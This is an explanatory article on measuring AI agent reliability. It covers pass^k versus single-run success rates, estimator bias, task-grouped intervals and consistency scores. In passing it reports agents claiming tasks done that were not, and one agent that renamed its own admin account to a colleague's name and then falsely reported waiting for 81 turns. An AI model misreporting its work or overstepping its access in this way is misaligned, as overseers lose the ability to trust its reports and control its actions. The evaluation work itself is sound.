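# Measuring whether AI agents succeed every time, and how long they stay on course

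## What a single success rate leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task. It may search a customer database, edit files, click through a web page or send a message, choosing each action based on the result of the last. Developers and researchers compare agents mainly by the share of tasks they solve on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a way of checking the results. That share is a reasonable first measure of what an agent can do, but a poor guide to whether it would solve the same task again or how long it can work before losing track of its goal. Both matter once the agent is in use, and both now have their own measures.

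### The parts of an agent test

A language model only produces text, which is made up of tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. The *harness*, which many papers call a "scaffold", is the software that turns some of this text into actions. It sends the model its instructions and the history so far, carries out the model's tool calls, returns the results, and enforces limits on time or cost. The text it sends must fit within the model's *context window*, the number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Long tasks can generate more text than fits, and some harnesses then summarise or discard the older part.

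Researchers differ on whether "agent" includes the harness. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, use it only for the model and its prompting. Most evaluation work treats the model and harness as one unit, which makes sense because the harness can affect results substantially. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the coding model Devstral-2 in two harnesses on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real issues from software projects. It solved 63.5% in one harness and 34.9% in the other. A leaderboard entry that names only the model leaves out the harness, which made a difference of almost 30 points in this test.

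A *run* is one complete attempt at a task, and its *trajectory* is the full record of the agent's actions and the responses to them. A *grader* decides whether the run succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches the graders for a support agent handling a frustrated customer's refund request. One checks the company's records for a resolved ticket and a processed refund, because an agent can claim at the end of a run to have done something it has not. Another checks the trajectory for the required tool calls, which verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100, and send a confirmation. A third grader, a separate language model, judges whether the reply showed empathy and explained the decision clearly.

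The most commonly reported score is *pass@1*, the probability that a single run succeeds, averaged over tasks. Estimating a probability well takes repeated runs, but Bjarnason and colleagues point out that most researchers run the agent once per task and report the fraction that passed. So a published score of 90% usually means that one version of a model, in one harness, tried each task once and passed nine in ten.

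### A refund agent that succeeds 90% of the time

Suppose a retailer tests a refund agent once on each of 100 different requests, and it handles 90 correctly. The agent might get the same 90 requests right every time and the same ten wrong, or it might have a 90% chance of success on every request. If the retailer now sends each request five times, the first kind of agent gets 90 requests right all five times. The second kind has a 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, chance of getting a given request right all five times, so it does this for only about 59 requests, even though its average success rate is still 90%. Testing each request once can't distinguish the two kinds of agent. The metric pass^k, the probability that all *k* runs at a task succeed, was designed to measure this difference.

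Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe an airline's agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. Two customers with the same case can therefore get different answers, and the airline may face legal claims as well as complaints. An agent that always fails on the same kinds of request is much easier to manage, because someone can identify the failures and either fix them or send those requests to a human.

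Real agents fall between these extremes. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 ten runs at each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer work. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times, so about 42% were solved in some runs but not others. The research organisation METR reports a similar mixture in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

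The retailer would also like to know which requests will fail, and an average success rate helps little with that. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two issues from the web framework Django, which one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one issue in nine runs and the other in only one, so its average of 50% describes neither. Repeated runs would at least show that difference, and the retailer could then avoid giving the agent the harder kind of request.

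This remedy doesn't work for tasks that a model sometimes completes and sometimes fails. In the five collections of repeated runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, between 22% and 41% of model-task pairs had both successes and failures, and more attempts per task would raise these shares. For these pairs, knowing the task isn't enough to predict how a run will end. Watching the early part of the run doesn't help much either, because the monitors the researchers tested could barely distinguish failing runs from successful runs at the same task until later in the work.

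A single success rate also leaves out how long the tasks are. The retailer's 100 test requests may each take a handful of steps, such as looking up the order, checking the policy and paying, so a 90% score on them is weak evidence about a dispute that spans a dozen orders and two payment methods. Treating the dispute as ten stages, each with a 90% chance of success, gives an overall chance of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. This calculation assumes that every stage is equally hard and that an early mistake has no effect on later stages. Chen and colleagues consider independent compounding of this kind a useful null model, meaning a baseline to compare data with, and they cite several experiments that depart from it. The calculation is fine as a warning, but it is close to worthless as a forecast for the dispute without runs on tasks of that length.

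### Assisting a person and replacing one

How much this matters depends on what happens to the agent's output. Occasional success is useful if a coding agent fixes a certain bug only 30% of the time but the project has a test that reliably recognises a correct fix. Five independent attempts will include at least one correct fix with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, and the test will identify it. The refund agent cannot work this way because each attempt may send a payment before anyone can compare the results. Its first action is final, so at 1,000 requests a day, a 90% success rate means about 100 wrong outcomes a day.

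Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation from automation. In augmentation, a person reviews the agent's work before it takes effect, so an erratic suggestion is just an annoyance. They think this is why coding assistants spread so widely despite imperfect reliability. In automation, the agent's work takes effect without review. In their view, a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures can be good enough for an assistant, but not for an agent that works on its own.

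The distinction seems right, though human review is a weaker safeguard in some places than it sounds. A reviewer helps only when errors are visible and checking takes less effort than doing the work. METR (2026) notes that some tasks, where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify, are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Review is also less common on harder work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, among calls made through the company's public programming interface.

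In the same data, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified each call without the rest of the run as context, so the figures are rough. They are also per call, and a run can contain a hundred calls, any one of which could be a bad irreversible action that makes the whole run a failure.

Consistency is not desirable in every task. Rabanser and colleagues mention brainstorming tools, where an agent that returned the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use. An agent can also be consistently wrong, so a consistency figure should be reported with a success rate.

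### Which length?

"How long can an agent work?" is ambiguous because people measure length in at least five units. Human working time is how long a skilled person would need for the task. Steps are the agent's actions, and tokens are the units of text it reads and writes. Wall-clock time is the time that elapses while the agent works. The fifth unit is the number of actions that change the outside world, such as making a payment, sending a message or deleting a file.

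An agent can go off course during a run and never recover. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a run in a simulated software company. The agent's task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository through the company chat, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged in as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

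This run was fairly long when measured in steps, with 98 actions. Only two of them, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, and those two caused all the damage. Other runs are long when measured in tokens. Wang and colleagues point to a simulated vending-machine business in which runs exceed 20 million tokens, although the individual decisions are simple.

People probably confuse human working time with wall-clock time more than any other pair of measures. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median stretch of uninterrupted work in early 2026 lasted about 45 seconds, and only about one stretch in a thousand exceeded 42 minutes. METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, the length of task at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time, was nearly five hours. Anthropic explains that these figures don't conflict, because the five hours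 are the time a human would need, and METR's tests involve no human interaction, whereas Claude Code users interrupt the agent and it stops to ask them questions. METR also reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A task is long in the relevant sense when later steps depend on earlier ones, as when each repair to a complex system reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous repairs. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could do them in parallel. By the same reasoning, a refund agent that clears 1,000 unrelated requests in a day hasn't shown whether it can complete long tasks. Chen and colleagues stress that the number of steps a task takes is independent of the number of tokens a model can attend to, because a harness can summarise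 earlier steps to fit a long task into a short context window, at some risk of losing a detail that matters later.

Wang and colleagues distinguish the length a task requires from the length a run actually takes. Repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. The extra sixty are a sign of trouble rather than endurance, so comparisons of run length can mislead. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an analysis of 9,374 coding trajectories by Mehtiyev and Assunção, in which each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, but the relationship often reversed when different agents were compared on the same task. Required length is therefore a better basis for measuring how performance changes with longer work, but it is harder to obtain because it can't be read from the agent's own log.

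### Coherence

On a long task, an agent's steps must fit together as well as make sense individually. An agent is *coherent* if it keeps acting on one goal and plan, without drifting, forgetting or contradicting itself. The plan may change, so an agent that abandons a failed approach for a better one remains coherent. Chen and colleagues, who define coherence similarly, describe a single "evolving" representation of the goal and the plan.

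Coherence is a property of a single run, while consistency is a comparison between runs. An agent that renamed its account and waited for Alex Turner in every run would be highly consistent, but that would not make it any more coherent.

Deciding where coherence ends is harder than defining it. In the Alex Turner run, an observer looking for the first action outside the task would choose the renaming, which happened somewhere in the first 17 turns. An observer tracking progress towards the copied repository might choose the misdirected message, because nothing useful happened after it. Software that detects loops would raise an alarm some way into the waiting, after enough repetition. A check for self-contradiction might find nothing, because the agent reported the same thing 81 times.

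The term "coherence horizon", meaning how far into a run an agent keeps making coherent progress, has the same problem. Researchers measure it in several competing ways. Some estimate how long a task can be, in the time it would take a human, before the agent is unlikely to succeed. Others estimate how the risk of failure changes from one stretch of work to the next, or look for the step where a breakdown begins. For open-ended work, such as running a simulated business, they track how long the results keep improving. There is no agreed unit and no general way to convert between these measures, so a coherence horizon of "100" could mean 100 steps, minutes or simulated days.

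## How pass^k is defined and estimated

Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *τ-bench* for customer-service agents. They adapted it from pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which researchers already used for models that write code.

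### From pass@k to pass^k

Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. *PythonSaga* (2024), a study of coding benchmarks, traces the metric to work by Kulal and colleagues in 2019, and the usual way of estimating it comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Yao and colleagues defined pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed, because a customer-service agent usually gets only one chance with each customer.

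If an agent has probability *p* of solving a task in one run, and the runs are independent, pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Both equal *p* when *k* is 1, but as *k* grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, GPT-5 had a pass@10 of 78% and a pass^10 of 36%.

τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each of them a second language model plays a customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. One retail customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will only do one of these, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts. The run succeeds only if the agent's sole change to the shop's database is the return of the bottle and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

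The database and the customer's instructions stay the same in every run of a task, but the language models playing the agent and the customer can word their messages differently. Pass^k on τ-bench therefore measures whether the agent solves the same task every time, even when the conversation varies. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best of the twelve models that Yao and colleagues tested, solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run but had a pass^8 below 25%. GPT-4o is now an old model, but many later benchmarks have adopted pass^k.

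Faults in the test itself also matter more when every run has to succeed. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed GPT-4o runs and traced four of them to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they then fixed. If the simulated customer instead spoiled 5% of conversations at random, a perfect agent would score 95% at *k* = 1 but only 66% (0.95⁸) at *k* = 8.

### Estimating it from a limited number of runs

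Nobody knows *p* in advance. A tester runs the agent *n* times on a task, counts *c* successes, and has to estimate p^k from those two numbers. Yao and colleagues use

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The benchmark score is the average of this estimate over tasks. The matching estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs, chosen from the tester's *n* runs, in which every run succeeded. Ten runs make 45 possible pairs. If eight of the runs succeeded, 28 of those pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 28/45, or about 62%.

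This estimator is *unbiased*, which means that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true value. The runs in any group of *k* chosen before the experiment starts, such as the first *k*, all succeed with probability p^k, so the expected share of all-success groups is also p^k. The groups overlap, so their results are correlated, but correlation doesn't change the expected value of an average.

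The argument assumes that the runs are independent and that *p* is the same in each. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) address this in Thinkingbox, their benchmark of 507 business tasks, by resetting the database before each run and keeping runs from sharing records or stored results. If a refund from the first run were still on file, for example, the second run would be a different task.

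The estimator also requires *k* to be at most *n*. When *k* is larger, no unbiased estimate exists, because the expected value of anything calculated from *n* runs is a polynomial in *p* of degree at most *n*, and p^k has a higher degree.

A tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate and raise it to the *k*-th power, which statisticians call a plug-in estimate. For an agent that succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, the two methods start out close and then separate:

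| k | C(8, k) / C(10, k) | 0.8^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 62.2% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 46.7% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 22.2% | 32.8% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 16.8% |

At *k* = 8 there are 45 possible groups, and only one of them excludes both failed runs, so the unbiased estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. The plug-in estimate is more than seven times as high.

It would be a mistake to read the 2.2% as the agent's real chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Suppose the agent's true success rate on this task is 80%, so that its true pass^8 is 16.8%. Ten runs won't always produce exactly eight successes, and both estimates swing widely with the count:

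| Successes in 10 runs | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 | Plug-in estimate of pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| Average over all outcomes | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The unbiased estimator is right on average, but its standard deviation here is 30 percentage points, and none of its possible values is closer to the true 16.8% than 20%. The plug-in estimate is exactly right when the agent succeeds eight times, but over all outcomes it averages 28.7%, far above the true value, and it is almost as noisy as the unbiased estimator.

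The noise is so large because any two groups of eight runs drawn from ten share at least six runs, so the 45 groups together carry little more information than one. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the estimator's exact variance from these overlaps. They also explain that the plug-in estimate is too high on average because raising a number to the *k*-th power is a convex operation. A success count above its expected value therefore raises the average estimate more than an equally large shortfall lowers it.

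The bias is largest with one run per task. Each observed success rate is then 0 or 1, and raising either to a power leaves it unchanged, so the plug-in estimate of pass^8 equals pass@1. The plug-in method overestimates pass^k, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* showed that it consistently underestimates pass@k.

Averaging over tasks reduces the noise but not the bias. Over 100 independent tasks like this one, the standard error of the unbiased estimate falls from 30 points to 3, while the plug-in estimate stays about 12 points too high. The unbiased estimator is therefore the right choice for a benchmark score, but neither estimator is reliable for pass^8 on a single task with ten runs. A *k* well below *n* helps in both cases. How many runs to do depends on why identical runs differ.

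### Why uneven difficulty matters

Pass^k is the average of p^k over tasks. People sometimes read the notation as a power and estimate pass^k by raising an agent's overall success rate to the *k*-th power, but the two are equal only if every task is equally hard for the agent. This error is separate from the plug-in bias and usually much larger.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^k scores, and the gap widens quickly with *k*. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and fails the rest has a pass^8 of 60%, while one with a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt has a pass^8 of 0.6⁸, or 1.7%.

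GPT-4o's retail result lies between these extremes. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or 1.9%, but it was just under 25%. Yao and colleagues ran a related model, GPT-4-turbo, at least 40 times on each retail task and found that its success rate varied widely from task to task. An agent that always solved 24% of the tasks and had a 49% chance of solving each of the others would match both of GPT-4o's scores, though many other mixtures would too.

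On other benchmarks, pass^k is also much higher than it would be if every task were equally difficult. In the coding tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, which had ten runs per task, Devstral-2 had a pass@1 of 63.5% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, compared with 10.3% under equal difficulty. DeepSWE-preview, a weaker model in a different harness, had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, compared with 0.5%. On Thinkingbox, the open model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of its runs and had a pass^20 of 10.9%, compared with about two in a million.

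A retailer might be able to safely hand over about a quarter of its requests to its agent, and it would be useful to find out which ones. If the retailer relied on 0.61⁸, it would wrongly conclude that almost none are safe to hand over.

Pass^1 and pass^2 are enough to measure how much difficulty varies between tasks. Pass^1 is the mean of *p* over tasks and pass^2 is the mean of p², so pass^2 minus the square of pass^1 is the variance of *p* between tasks. This variance is 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.24 for the agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks, and zero for the agent with a 60% chance on every task.

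*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting such a figure as a share of the total variance, known as the intraclass correlation. For pass-or-fail results, the total variance is pass^1 × (1 − pass^1), which is also 0.24 for both agents, so the shares are 1 and 0. The higher the share, the more the outcome depends on the task rather than on chance. The share also depends on which tasks are chosen, so it isn't a pure measure of the agent's consistency. For example, adding impossible tasks to a benchmark can raise it without any change in the agent.

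Uneven difficulty affects how to interpret METR's time horizons. A time horizon of two hours could mean that an agent always solves half of all two-hour tasks, or that it has a 50% chance of solving each one. METR says the truth is somewhere in between. On tasks close to its time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the GPT-5 agent always solved a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest only some of the time.

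If an agent always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and solves the rest about half the time, its average success rate is about 50%. If all the tasks were equally difficult, that average would give a pass^6 of 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. The actual pass^6 is about a third or slightly more because of the tasks the agent always solves. This is much more useful to someone deciding what to delegate than an even chance on every task, provided they can tell which third a new task belongs to.

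However, METR usually runs each task six times, and an agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will succeed in all six runs 53% of the time. With more runs, the agent would probably fail at least once on some of the tasks in the "always" third. Similarly, a few of the tasks it "never" solved may be very hard for it rather than impossible.

### Intervals that respect the grouping of runs

A pass^k score needs an interval showing how far chance could have moved it. Treating repeated runs as independent can make that interval much too narrow. Twenty runs on each of 20 tasks produce 400 results, but these aren't independent, because most runs on a hard task will fail.

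Milletarì and Kundu show the problem with simulated data of this size. They gave each of 20 tasks a success probability drawn at random between 0 and 1, simulated 20 runs of each task, and got an overall success rate of 48.25%. Treating the 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 43–53%, while grouping them by task gives a standard error of 7.3 points and an interval of about 34–63%.

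Their formula for the variance of the average success rate has two parts:

(variance of *p* between tasks) / M + (average of p(1 − p)) / (n × M)

where M is the number of tasks and *n* is the number of runs at each. More runs shrink only the second part. In the simulation, even an infinite number of runs per task would leave a standard error of about 6.5 points, because 20 tasks are a small sample of all the tasks that the agent might meet.

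Pass^k has the same structure, with each task's p^k in place of *p*. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the unbiased per-task estimates divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true pass^8 is 1/9, or 11%. A test of 20 such tasks has a standard error of at least 4.8 points, however many times each task is run, so the interval extends from about 2% to 21%.

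Many researchers instead use a bootstrap, recalculating the score on thousands of random resamples of the data to see how much it varies. They have to resample whole tasks, each with all of its runs. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (October 2026) does this with 15 tasks and five runs of each, and reports that intervals calculated over individual attempts are typically about 1.5 times narrower.

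That ratio is smaller than the factor of 2.9 in Milletarì and Kundu's simulation, mostly because the number of runs per task differs. By their formula, ignoring the groups makes the interval too narrow by a factor of √(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of runs per task and *r* is the intraclass correlation. In their simulation *r* should be about a third, so the factor grows from 1.5 for five runs per task to 2.7 for twenty.

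The right interval also depends on which tasks the score is meant to cover. A company that only wants to know how an agent performs on its 50 standard requests can treat those tasks as fixed. The interval then leaves out the variation between tasks, and more runs can make it as narrow as the company likes. Most people want to know how the agent will do on new tasks, so they need the wider interval that includes this variation. Even that interval assumes that the benchmark is a random sample of the work, and Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

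Two agents that attempt the same tasks can still be compared quite precisely. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* uses the same resampled tasks for both agents and calculates an interval for the difference between their scores, so the effect of tasks that are hard for both largely cancels out. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap would ignore the fact that the agents attempted the same tasks.

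### Repeating one task or drawing different ones

Some papers use the name pass^k for a different experiment. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) tested agents on ServiceNow, a platform companies use for IT requests and other internal work. The benchmark has 33 types of task, such as ordering a laptop or creating an incident report, and ten instances of each type with different records and details. The agent attempted each instance once, and pass^k is the probability that the agent succeeds on all *k* instances drawn from the same type.

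A command-line agent using Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 78.7% of instances, with a pass^10 of 40.6%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent succeeded on 73.3% of instances but completed all ten instances for only three of the 33 types, or 9.1%. The command-line agents were most consistent on clearly specified actions, with a pass^10 of 69.4% for catalogue orders and 55.0% for filling in forms. Their pass^10 was zero in every category that involved reading or computing a displayed value.

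These numbers can't be compared with τ-bench's, because the same behaviour can produce different scores under the two methods. An agent might always handle nine of ten refund requests of the same type correctly and always get the tenth wrong. If the tester repeats each request ten times, nine of the ten have a perfect record and pass^10 is 90%. If the tester counts the ten requests as instances of one type, the type fails and pass^10 is zero.

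Repeating the same task isolates run-to-run variation, so it suits a developer who wants to know whether an agent is erratic. Using different instances of a task suits a manager who wants to hand over a whole category of work, because next week's laptop orders won't be copies of last week's. Bechard and colleagues argue for different instances on these grounds, and observe that an automation that succeeds four times in five still needs supervision. Their design is also cheaper, because the ten instances were already in the benchmark. A single pass over all their agents and platforms cost about $8,650, and ten repetitions would have cost about $86,500.

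Failures are harder to interpret when the instances of a task vary. If an agent completes nine out of ten different laptop orders, the order it failed may have been harder, or the agent may have been unlucky. Only running that order repeatedly can show which explanation is right.

Other researchers hold the task fixed and vary the conditions around it. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, changed the simulated customer's personality and saw pass rates of 50% and 100% for different customers with the same task. They ran only 19 of these simulations, so the result is weak evidence at most. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) makes the broader objection that pass^k on τ-bench measures only consistency, because Yao and colleagues never rephrased the task or made a tool fail. The objection is fair, since an agent can have a perfect pass^8 when every tool works and still fail the first time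 a payment service times out.

### Choosing k

There is no standard value of *k*. *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step work in real products, uses 3. Bjarnason and colleagues highlight 5, Yao and colleagues 8, Bechard and colleagues 10, and Li and colleagues 20. The open model Kimi-K3 has a pass^3 of 58.8% on E-Bench and a pass^20 of 17.6% on Thinkingbox, but we can't tell from these scores which benchmark is harder because they use different values of *k*.

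The objection that *k* is arbitrary has some force, particularly because the choice can change a ranking. In the ServiceNow tests, the command-line agent scored 78.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 77.0% with GPT-5.4 at *k* = 1. At *k* = 3, GPT-5.4 led by 65.5% to 59.6%, and it still led at *k* = 10. The tests covered only 33 task types, so these gaps may be partly due to chance, but they show how a developer could choose the *k* that makes its own product look best.

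A larger *k* sets a stricter standard for each task. For p^k to reach one half, an agent needs a success rate on the task of 79% at *k* = 3, 92% at *k* = 8 and 97% at *k* = 20. Pass^k is thus roughly a count of the tasks that the agent solves more often than a threshold set by *k*. Reporting the whole curve from *k* = 1 upwards, as *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* does up to *k* = 5, avoids having to choose a single *k* and leaves much less room for selective reporting.

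Someone who needs a single pass^k figure should set *k* to the number of successes in a row that the intended use requires. If an agent compiles a sales report every weekday and a manager relies on all five reports before anyone checks them, *k* is 5. If an agent must update 20 linked records and one error spoils the batch, *k* is 20, and the test should use varied records rather than one record 20 times.

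For some uses, pass^k is the wrong measure at any *k*. A retailer's refund agent that handles 1,000 unrelated requests a day will make some mistakes, and its pass^1000 will be close to zero unless it is almost perfect. If each wrong refund costs about the same and doesn't affect the others, the retailer can calculate its expected loss from pass@1 alone, by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests and the cost of an error. Pass^k is useful when one failure ruins a series, or when the retailer wants to know whether the agent fails on the same requests every time.

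A use may also require a *k* larger than the number of runs that is practical. Extrapolating the curve is risky because at large *k* nearly all of the score comes from tasks with success rates close to 100%, and these are the hardest to tell apart. An agent that solves a task 99% of the time has about a 90% chance of succeeding on all of 10 runs, but about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100.

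## Consistency as a property separate from accuracy

Pass^k combines how often an agent succeeds with how alike its runs are. If one agent fails a task in all five runs and another succeeds in four of the five, both get a pass^5 of zero on that task, though only the second is unpredictable. Researchers need a separate measure of consistency to find out whether agents are becoming more consistent as well as more accurate. In 2026 Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University proposed a set of such measures and used them to argue that agents' reliability has improved much more slowly than their accuracy.

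### Four dimensions of reliability

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't fit AI agents yet. Researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a failure, because an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route. Nobody can list all the requests an agent will receive, and the software and data around it keep changing. The team instead chose four concerns that recur in the safety standards for aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and railways.

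*Consistency* is how similar repeated runs are under the same conditions. *Robustness* is how well accuracy holds up when a tool fails, the data format changes or a user words the request differently. The team divides the agent's accuracy under these changes by its normal accuracy and caps the result at 1. *Predictability* is how well the agent's confidence matches its results. The agent rates its own confidence after each task, and the score is 1 minus the average squared difference between that rating and the result, with success as 1 and failure as 0. *Safety* covers how often the agent breaks a rule, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity, and how serious the violations are.

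The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because averaging would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still have a high score.

### Scoring consistency

The team's main measure is outcome consistency. A task's score is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of its runs that succeed, and the agent's score is the average over tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. Four successes in five runs give a score of 0.36, and the airline agent that approved the same refund in three of five runs scores 0.04.

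The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which is p(1 − p) and can't exceed 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². Two runs at the same task end the same way with probability p² + (1 − p)², and (2p − 1)² is twice that probability minus 1. An outcome consistency of 0.6 therefore means that two runs agree 80% of the time.

By design, an agent that always fails has a perfect score of 1, because p̂ = 0 gives the same result as p̂ = 1. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's live dashboard, describes an early version of the harness in which a missing software import made agents fail every task that involved a spreadsheet. Each of those tasks would have counted as perfectly consistent. On the dashboard's leaderboard, the least accurate of 15 agents succeeds 16.7% of the time but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency,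 0.80. The agent with the lowest consistency, 0.55, succeeds 50.3% of the time.

Two further scores compare the agent's actions across runs. The first is based on the mix of action types, such as searches, edits and messages, regardless of their order. For each pair of runs at a task, Rabanser and colleagues calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two mixes, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share no action types. They average this over pairs and tasks and subtract the average from 1.

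The other score takes the order of actions into account. It uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list of actions into the other, divided by the length of the longer list. Suppose a refund agent looks up the purchase, checks the policy, pays and sends a message, and in the next run it checks the policy before looking up the purchase. The pair scores 1 on mix because both runs contain the same actions, but 0.5 on order because two of the four positions differ.

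Resource use can vary too. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens for one request and 50,000 for an identical one, which makes budgeting very hard. To score consistency, they divide the standard deviation of each resource, such as money, time or tool calls, by its mean, average these ratios, and raise e to the negative of that average. The score is 0.78 if the standard deviation is a quarter of the mean, and 0.37 if the two are equal. They include only successful runs, because failures that end early could make resource use look erratic. The overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources.

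### Why five runs flatter an agent

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, which makes agents look more consistent than they are. Suppose a task has a true success probability of *p*, and the K runs at it are independent. The expected value of a square is the square of the expected value plus the variance, and the variance of 2p̂ − 1 is 4p(1 − p)/K. The average score is therefore

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

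At *p* = 0.5 the true score is 0, but with five runs the average score is 1/5, or 0.2. The runs behave like five coin flips. All five agree 1/16 of the time, for a score of 1. They split four to one 5/16 of the time, for a score of 0.36, and three to two 10/16 of the time, for a score of 0.04. The average is 0.0625 + 0.1125 + 0.025 = 0.2.

| True success rate | True score | Average score with 5 runs | Average score with 3 runs |
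|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Because 4p(1 − p) equals 1 − (2p − 1)², every score moves 1/K of the way towards 1. Multiplying the measured score by K, subtracting 1 and dividing by K − 1 corrects for this. With five runs, a measured 0.80 becomes 0.75 and 0.55 becomes 0.44. If every agent has the same number of runs, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged but widens the gaps between scores, by a quarter in the case of five runs. Scores from a three-run test and a five-run test are not comparable without the correction.

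The Princeton researchers defend the uncorrected formula as a description of the runs that took place, not an estimate of how the agent would behave in others. That definition is reasonable, but most people who look up a consistency score want to know how the agent will behave the next time it runs.

The published formula corrects an error that four readers independently found in the preprint. The preprint divided the sample variance by the largest variance possible at the task's own success rate. For pass-or-fail data, this ratio is K/(K − 1), which is above 1, whenever the runs disagree. The score was then negative, and the software set it to zero. The preprint's outcome consistency was therefore just the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, and a task with four successes in five scored zero, the same as a task with three. Outcome-consistency figures from the preprint and the final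 paper are not comparable.

### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's questions require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and each has a short factual answer. The team used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set and only the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors. The agents attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it. The team then tested them with reworded instructions, reformatted data and simulated tool failures.

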